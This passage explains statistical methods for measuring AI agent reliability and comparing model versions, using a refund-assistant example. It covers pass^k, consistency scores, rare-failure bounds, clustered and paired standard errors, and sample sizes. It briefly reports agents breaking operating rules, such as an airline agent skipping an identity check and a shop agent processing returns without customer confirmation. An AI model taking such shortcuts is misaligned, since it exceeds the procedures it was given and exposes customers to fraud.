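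GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, succeeded in 61% of runs on the 115 shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This is a sign of inconsistency, as Yao and colleagues said, but if GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and much less reliable on others, which puts it somewhere between the erratic assistant and the steady one.

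Other tests show the same mixture. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has run many agents several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these sets of repeated runs. The runs in 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would have done so if the runs had been independent. The paper also cites a study of the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when the agent had to succeed in all four runs.

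How often a failure repeats can depend on what went wrong. *CausalDS* (2026) gave data-analysis agents three runs at each task. Mistakes in handling the data recurred in all three runs about half the time, and reasoning mistakes did so about a third of the time. Tool failures rarely recurred. Retrying is therefore more likely to fix a tool failure than a data-handling mistake.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

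Testers don't know a task's true success rate $p$, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% has a pass^2 of 25%. In two test runs, both will fail a quarter of the time, only one will succeed half of the time, and both will succeed a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, for an average estimate of 37.5%.

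Yao and colleagues use an estimator that is right on average. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21.4%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 31.6%. In the 50% example, the estimator gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which average to the correct 25% when weighted by their probabilities.

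Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain the difference in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The obvious method in effect counts the same run more than once, as if each repeat were new evidence. The better estimator needs at least k runs per task.

They also warn against calculating pass^k from the overall average. For the steady assistant, this would give 31.6% instead of 75%, because the calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Testers should estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

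A perfect record on one task is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable on it. The erratic assistant has a 31.6% chance of passing any given task four times out of four, so in a test of 100 tasks with four runs each, it would look completely reliable on about 32 of them.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. The steady assistant scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.56. But the ratio partly reflects accuracy, because an equally erratic assistant with a 95% success rate on every task would score 0.90.

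An average success rate can also rise while a model gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after additional training on business tasks. The average success rate rose by between 3.9 and 14.5 points in each of five areas, including retail and banking support, but the observed rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. Many of these falls could be chance, since only 164 changes, rises and falls combined, were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

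In the same comparison, the training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do. The trained model was clearly better on a single attempt, but with five attempts per task the difference was no longer statistically clear, and with 20 the two models did almost equally well. The higher single-attempt success rate is still a real improvement for a refund assistant, which gets only one attempt.

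### Twenty steps at 99%

An average success rate for single steps can be just as misleading. If an agent needs 20 steps to handle a refund and gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is

$$0.99^{20} = 0.818$$

Nearly one refund in five would contain a mistake. To finish 95% of refunds without a mistake, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

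The calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the result, that mistakes are independent and that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs, none of which is true of real agents.

An agent can recover from some mistakes. If it looks up the wrong order, notices that the name doesn't match and tries again, the customer gets the right answer. An agent that repairs half its mistakes this way would complete 90% of refunds correctly, rather than 82%.

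Mistakes also cluster. If an outage breaks every step in 1% of conversations and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 99% of refunds succeed from start to finish. Multiplying the steps' success rates would therefore underestimate how many refunds succeed. But when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes, multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail, since models tend to make the same errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

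Zhao asked two open reasoning models to carry out a series of steps that a program could check, then asked for twice as many. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when more steps followed. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore overstate how well an agent handles each step of a long one.

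Zhao shows why you can't work out how the risk of failure changes during a task by comparing short tasks with long ones. If half of all refund requests carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By the twentieth step, most of the difficult requests have failed, and the average risk among those still going is 2.3%. The agent seems to become more dependable as it works, even though the risk in each request never changed.

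### Twelve measures in place of one

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure what average success rates leave out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors.

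Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and then introduced three kinds of disturbance. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations. They made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and refused connections. They changed the format of the data, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

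After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules. The researchers used all this data to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request has new wording |
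| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity of the violations that did occur |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months that the models span, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, whose open-ended questions allow more kinds of mistakes.

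Consistency was the weakest area. Even the newest models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, the cost of repeating the same task varied widely, which makes budgeting difficult. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, publish the results in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its entry for GPT-5.5, *Agent: GPT-5.5*, lists an accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other, with consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 out of 1.

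Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording the request lowered some models' accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. The test's design may partly explain the good result for failing tools. The researchers made 20% of calls faulty, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. A longer outage, such as a retailer's payment service being down for an hour, would be a harder test for its assistant.

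One aspect of predictability, calibration, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Another aspect, discrimination, generally improved on the airline tasks but stalled or worsened on GAIA. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The retailer needs both. An assistant that reports 75% confidence on every request and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

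On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the violations were mild or moderate.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits to their study. They used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do in practice, and tried only one harness for each. A model judged the violations, and model judges make mistakes. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. All 15 models are now at least six months old, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

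### Would a capable enough model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability would become pointless only if models reached perfect accuracy. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep writing harder tests. Until models are always right, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the erratic and steady assistants do.

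The reply is convincing for any system that still fails regularly. But the objection is partly right, because outcome consistency depends on accuracy more than the researchers' description of their metrics as independent of it suggests. If $s$ is the observed success rate on a task, that task's score is

$$(2s-1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent's true success rate on every task rises from 75% to 90% and then to 99%, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.64 and then to 0.96. Greater capability therefore raises this score automatically once the agent is almost certain to succeed on most tasks. It improves robustness to new wording much less, since a model can be almost perfect on the test's phrasing and still fail when a customer words the request differently.

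### Five runs make a coin flip look slightly consistent

The formula also has a flaw when the number of runs is small. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it can't in five runs, because it can't succeed in exactly half of them.

| Result of five runs | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.25% | 1.00 |
| Four against one | 31.25% | 0.36 |
| Three against two | 62.5% | 0.04 |

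Weighting each score by its probability gives 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2, so the coin-flip agent averages 0.2 despite having no consistency. The erratic assistant should score 0.25 but would average 0.40, while the steady assistant would still score 1.

The error shrinks as the number of runs grows. With $K$ runs, a coin-flip agent scores $1/K$ on average, so 30 runs would bring the score down to 0.03. *RevengeBench* (2026) cites research that recommends about 30 runs for a stable success rate on each question and treats its own five as a small sample. Testers who can't afford that many can correct the score, where $C$ is the measured value:

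$$\frac{K\,C-1}{K-1}$$

With five runs, this turns 0.20 into 0 and 0.40 into 0.25. The flaw makes inconsistent agents look better than they are and shrinks the gaps between agents by a fifth. It also means that scores from tests with different numbers of runs can't be compared directly. It doesn't change the ranking of agents tested with the same number of runs, because it shifts all their scores by the same rule.

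### Failures too rare for the test to catch

A success rate of 100% can hide failures too. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent test runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, $n$ runs would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

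| Test runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Suppose the refund assistant pays twice on one in every 1,000 requests. A test of 100 runs would miss the fault about 90% of the time. If the retailer then received 10,000 requests a day, the fault would appear about ten times on the first day.

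The rule holds only if the test runs are independent and resemble the requests that customers send. If the retailer runs 20 requests five times each and all 100 runs succeed, it still can't conclude that at most 3% of its customers' requests will fail, because the test covered only 20 requests. As many as 14% of customers' requests could be of a kind that always fails, and the test might not have included one. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about averages, that more attempts at the same tasks can't correct for a set of tasks that differs from real use.

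Pan, Hong and Xie point out that calculating a failure rate after launch requires a record of how much the system was used as well as a count of failures. Ten wrong payments in a month would be alarming among 1,000 requests but much less so among 300,000. Public reports of AI incidents rarely include usage figures.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

To learn about rare failures, engineers usually test under conditions that make failures more likely, rather than waiting for them to occur by chance. This is called accelerated testing. Pan, Hong and Xie describe how testers could apply it to AI systems by using them more, giving them difficult or faulty inputs, or changing the environment they run in.

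Take the double payment again. The team might suspect that it happens when the payment service is slow to confirm. If its logs show that this occurs in one request out of 200, the team can run 100 tests in which the service is always slow. If the assistant pays twice in 20 of them, the estimated rate for all requests is

$$\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{20}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

One hundred ordinary runs would probably have found nothing. The estimate depends on the logs accurately recording how often the service is slow, and on the assistant behaving in the test as it does with real customers. The method also finds only failures that somebody thought to look for.

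A retailer that runs its own model can also read the probabilities behind each choice. If a reply reaches the choice between "approved" and "denied", and "denied" has a probability of 0.1%, the team can see this in a single run instead of waiting for the wrong word to come up about once in 1,000 runs. This works best when one token settles the decision. If the model reasons first, a wrong decision may begin hundreds of tokens earlier, and one run would show only one of the many possible paths to a decision.

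### Why severity needs its own limit

A success rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

A system with a higher success rate can still cost more if its mistakes are more expensive. Suppose one refund assistant asks for an unnecessary document in 2% of requests, and each mistake takes $2 of staff time to fix. Over 1,000 requests, its mistakes cost $40. Another assistant makes a mistake in only 0.1% of requests, but each time it refunds a $5,000 order to the wrong person. Over 1,000 requests, its mistakes cost $5,000, which is 125 times as much, even though its success rate is 99.9% and the first assistant's is 98%.

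Some dangerous behavior doesn't lower the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the real customer, so the task succeeds, but a thief who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their test, which checks the final state of the database. An agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

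Averaging severity into an overall score doesn't solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to their severity, and calculate safety as

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

For one version of GPT-5.2, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* lists violations in 7.7% of airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. The safety score is 1 − 0.077 × 0.6, or 0.954. That looks excellent, but the agent broke a rule in about one task out of 13, and the rules cover things like charging the right amount. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and separately require that it not decline, because otherwise a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would look nearly perfect.

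Older industries set separate limits for the worst failures. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore can't rely on test flights alone and have to design aircraft so that a single fault doesn't cause a catastrophe.

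The retailer has a smaller version of the same problem. Even 1,000 test runs without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 serious failures a day at 10,000 daily requests. Since testing can't establish a low enough rate, the retailer has to limit the damage a failure can do. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend writing an agent's rules into permissions and independent checks that the agent can't override. An instruction in the prompt to ask a person before paying more than $100 works only if the model follows it. If the payment service blocks any larger payment without a staff member's approval, and any second refund of the same order, a single wrong decision can cost at most $100.

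A fault that affects every request at once could still cost $1 million in a day, so the service also needs a cap on the total it will pay out automatically.

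## How many tasks and runs does a comparison need?

Payment limits contain the damage a bad refund assistant can do, but the retailer still needs to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the retailer rewrites the prompt and runs both versions on the same 200 test requests. The old version succeeds on 160 (80%) and the new one on 170 (85%). The new prompt may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

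Published results often don't answer this question. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. The statistical methods have existed for decades in other sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied them to language models, and much of the later work builds on its formulas.

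### Two sources of noise

Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The retailer's 200 requests stand in for all the requests its customers might send. A score can then differ from the true success rate because the sample happens to contain unusually easy or hard requests, or because the assistant happens to do better or worse than usual in the test runs.

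Statisticians measure this noise as variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variances from independent sources simply add up. Let $x$ be a task's own success rate, the share of runs that would succeed if the retailer could run it forever. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance between tasks, which is large when some tasks are easy and others hard. $E[\sigma^2]$ is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. If each run either passes or fails, $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average of $x(1-x)$. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give.

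Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success rates $x$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of $x$ is then 1/2 and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3. The variance between tasks is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12, and the variance within tasks is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. With one run per task, the total variance is their sum, 1/4.

### Why more runs help only up to a point

Running each task more times reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between runs of the same task. The table applies the formula to Miller's example and adds the standard error for a test of 50 tasks.

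| Runs per task | Variance per task | Share of the one-run variance | Standard error with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 100% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 1/6 | 67% | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 1/8 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1/10 | 40% | 4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 33% | 4.1 points |

Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding tasks can reduce it.

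The right number of runs per task depends on the system. The erratic assistant described earlier succeeds 75% of the time on every request, so all the variance lies within tasks, and repeating a task adds as much information as testing a new one. The steady assistant always succeeds on three quarters of the requests and always fails on the rest, so repeating a task adds no information. Real agents fall between the two, so a team should first run a small set of tasks several times and use the results to estimate the variance within and between tasks.

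If the total number of runs is fixed and the team has plenty of tasks, it should run each task once, because every run on a new task reduces both kinds of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing the same number of model calls on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that first added questions and then varied the wording of the prompt.

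Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to write. If a task costs $c_t$ to create and a run costs $c_r$, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about this many runs per task:

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\times\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{\text{Var}(x)}}$$

Suppose an employee spends $20 of time on each task, writing the request and settling the right decision, and each run costs $0.20. If difficulty is evenly spread, the formula gives about 14 runs per task. If the retailer uses the same tasks to test 50 versions, each task costs only $0.40 per test, and the formula gives two runs. The formula applies to the average score, not to pass^k, which needs at least k runs of each task.

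### Fifty tasks run ten times are not 500 results

A team that runs 50 tasks ten times each can get the correct standard error by averaging the ten runs of each task, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so they are not independent. If the average score is 50% and the task averages have a variance of 0.1, the standard error is the square root of 0.1/50, or 4.5 points. Treating all 500 results as independent would give the square root of 0.25/500, or 2.2 points, which is half the correct value.

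The smaller figure would be wrong even if the retailer cared only about those 50 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only the 50 tasks matter, their difficulty is no longer a source of error, which leaves only the randomness of the runs.

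| What the team wants to know | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The success rate on these 50 tasks | 1.8 points |
| Nothing valid: 500 results treated as independent | 2.2 points |
| The success rate on all requests of this kind | 4.5 points |

The retailer needs the last figure because its customers won't send those 50 requests again. Many teams instead run the whole test several times and report how much the total score varied, which measures only the first kind of uncertainty, and does so inefficiently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 questions. Estimating this uncertainty from the five total scores gave about 500 times the variance of estimating it from the results for each question.

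### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can also resemble each other. If the retailer writes 20 refund requests and has a model reword each one ten ways, it has 200 tasks, but an assistant that misreads the policy on one wording will probably misread it on the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error takes account of what the tasks in a cluster have in common. In compact form, it is

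$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each task's score in cluster $c$ and the overall average. If the scores in a cluster mostly fall on the same side of the average, the differences add up and the standard error grows. If the tasks in a cluster have nothing in common, the differences largely cancel out, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

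Miller calculated clustered standard errors for results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. The questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%, so a team can't guess the size of the correction just from knowing that questions share a passage.

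Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how clustering affects a test of fixed size. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 school problems made from templates. Problems from the same template have different names and numbers but similar reasoning. When each set used 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across sets was 2.7 points. When each set used ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

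A simple formula from survey research, the design effect, shows how many independent tasks a clustered set is worth. If each cluster has $m$ tasks and $\rho$ is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates. With ten problems per template, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Real tasks can be much less correlated within a cluster. In SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the median $\rho$ across systems was 0.034. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

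Clustered methods need many clusters, and *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50. When Qiu used a method that redraws whole clusters at random, its intervals for 40 SWE-bench tasks contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects and never when they came from one. He got much better results by estimating the correlation from earlier tests and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. The retailer could do the same with test results from earlier versions of its assistant.

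The cautious choice is to count all prompts from the same source as one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested a model's attitudes with 30 questions in six wordings each, and treated the 180 prompts as 30 independent units. By that standard, the retailer's 200 reworded requests would count as 20.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

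The retailer ran both versions of its assistant on the same 200 requests, so it can compare them task by task. This is called a paired comparison. A request that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other too, and subtracting the two scores on each task removes the difficulty they share. The standard error then depends on how much the differences vary:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{n}}$$

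If the retailer ignored the pairing, the standard error of the five-point gain would be 3.8 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from −2.4 to 12.4, so the new version could be worse. The paired result depends on how often the two versions disagreed.

| Requests only the new version handled | Requests only the old version handled | Gain | 95% interval |
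|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 points | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 points | −1.9 to 11.9 |

In the first case, the gain is very unlikely to be luck. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would come up only 1.3% of the time. In the second case, the retailer can't tell whether the gain is luck. Each version's total score is the same in both cases, so a team that stores only totals can't tell which case it is in.

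The benefit of pairing varies. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he calculated how large a gap between two typical models must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap was 11 points with one run per problem and no pairing, 8 points with either pairing or averaging many runs alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. Doing both helps more because pairing removes noise from the difficulty the models share, and averaging removes noise from the luck of individual runs.

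Wang also found that, for most pairs, randomness between runs added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing two versions than when measuring one. He studied only tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and did not include the effect of clusters.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

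Before running a test, a team can calculate whether it is large enough to be worth running. It has to choose the smallest gap it wants to detect, the risk it accepts of seeing a gap that isn't there (usually 5%) and the test's power, the chance of detecting a gap that is there (usually 80%). Miller's formula gives the number of independent tasks:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

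The gap is $\delta$. The two $z$ values are usually 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The paired variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the versions' true success rates varies from task to task. The remaining terms are each version's variance within tasks, divided by its number of runs.

In Miller's example, the paired variance is 1/9, the gap is three points, and the runs add no noise, so the comparison needs 7.85 × (1/9) ÷ 0.03², or about 970, tasks. Miller says the 1/9 follows from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but his formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which would need about 730 tasks. A correlation of one third gives 1/9.

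For an assistant whose answers vary, 970 tasks are too few. The next table keeps the paired variance at 1/9 and adds a within-task variance of 1/6 for each version.

| Runs per task, for each version | Tasks to detect 3 points | Tasks to detect 5 points | Tasks to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 1,395 | 349 |
| 4 | 1,696 | 610 | 153 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 453 | 113 |
| Unlimited | 969 | 349 | 87 |

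Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. A retailer with 100 test requests can hope to detect a change of about ten points but will usually miss a change of three points, even if it runs each request many times.

These numbers are too high for an assistant that already works well, since results vary less when most runs succeed. Wang found that for many tests with one run per question, the variance of a paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 785 tasks at a 90% success rate, where the variance is 0.09, and about 2,180 at 50%. The rule is useful for judging a published result when the individual answers aren't available, but a team's own results are a better guide.

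A large enough test will also find differences too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models that succeed on 60% and 61% of runs on every question. With enough runs, the difference is certain, but it is still only one percentage point, and a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100% on true-or-false questions. The retailer should decide how large an improvement is worth having before it calculates how many tasks it needs.

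### Why lowering the temperature doesn't reduce the noise

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of randomness between test runs, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting.

His argument uses true-or-false questions on which the model's success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer. Success rates above 50% therefore become 1, those below 50% become 0, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4.

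With one run per question, the team gains nothing by lowering the temperature to zero, because the total variance at temperature 1 was also 1/4. With ten runs per question, its estimate becomes less precise. Averaging ten runs at temperature 1 lowers the variance to 1/10, but at temperature zero the ten runs are all the same, so the variance stays at 1/4. For 50 questions, the standard error is 7.1 points at temperature zero, compared with 4.5 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature has turned variation between runs into variation between questions, which averaging more runs can't reduce.

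Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

Wang's measurements support the argument. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the questions at 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8. Real services also keep some randomness at temperature zero. The retailer should test its assistant at the temperature its customers will get.

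### Noise that more tasks can't remove

A test's score also depends on choices that stay the same for every task, such as the prompt wording, the harness or the model that grades the answers. More results narrow the interval around the score, but the score still depends on those choices, as with the memory limits that Anthropic varied.

In Messing's tests that used model judges on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. Kaplan quotes the range as 40% to 60%. In another experiment, model judges chose the better of two answers in matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With 100 matches, intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the average result across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

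The same problem affects leaderboards. Terminal-Bench 2.0 publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of its 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals separated none of them. A company that has settled on one harness can leave out the variation between harnesses in its own comparisons, but it needs to allow for that variation when reading a leaderboard that used a different harness.

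### Very small test sets

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the interval on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 tasks, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer tasks.

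Perfect scores show the problem most clearly. If the assistant passes all 20 tasks, its results don't vary, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which contains the true success rates that could plausibly have produced the result:

$$\frac{n\hat{p}+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

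Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured success rate and $z$ is 1.96.

| Successes in 20 tasks | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 18 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% |

Even a correctly calculated confidence interval is very wide with 20 tasks. If an assistant succeeds on 18 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be 75% or 95%.

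Software can do these calculations, but the method it uses matters. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of results for each task and returns the gap between two models, an interval and a significance test. It calculates the interval for a paired gap by bootstrapping, the repeated resampling that Sarkar used to check his ranking. In simulations, Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 tasks, and he strongly advises against them at that size. His own library, evalstats, picks a method to suit the data and reports no statistics below 15 tasks. A retailer with 50 test requests would do better with evalstats, but with 1,000 the choice matters much less.

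### Many versions and early stopping

These calculations assume that the team makes only one comparison and decides in advance how to make it. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team that makes many will eventually find a difference that isn't there.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the six pairs has to pass at 0.83%. This lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the strongest result, then relaxes the threshold for each weaker one until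 a result fails.

Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models, from Llama 3 8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance, even though the test has 14,042 questions. He had only the total scores, so he could not run a paired test, which might have confirmed some of those gaps.

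Choosing the best of several versions causes a related problem, because the winner's score tends to be too high. Suppose the retailer tries ten prompts on 50 requests, with one run each, and all ten are equally good on every request. With evenly spread difficulty, random variation between runs alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and the best of the ten will on average score about nine points above its true success rate. If the retailer reports that score, it should expect a lower success rate after launch. It can avoid this by running the winner again on new requests and reporting only the second score.

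Companies have tested several variants of a model on public leaderboards and published only the best score. Messing cites an investigation which found that this happened with 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. He estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points to the rating in a sample with a median of 163 matches per model, but only about ten points with 3,464 votes per model.

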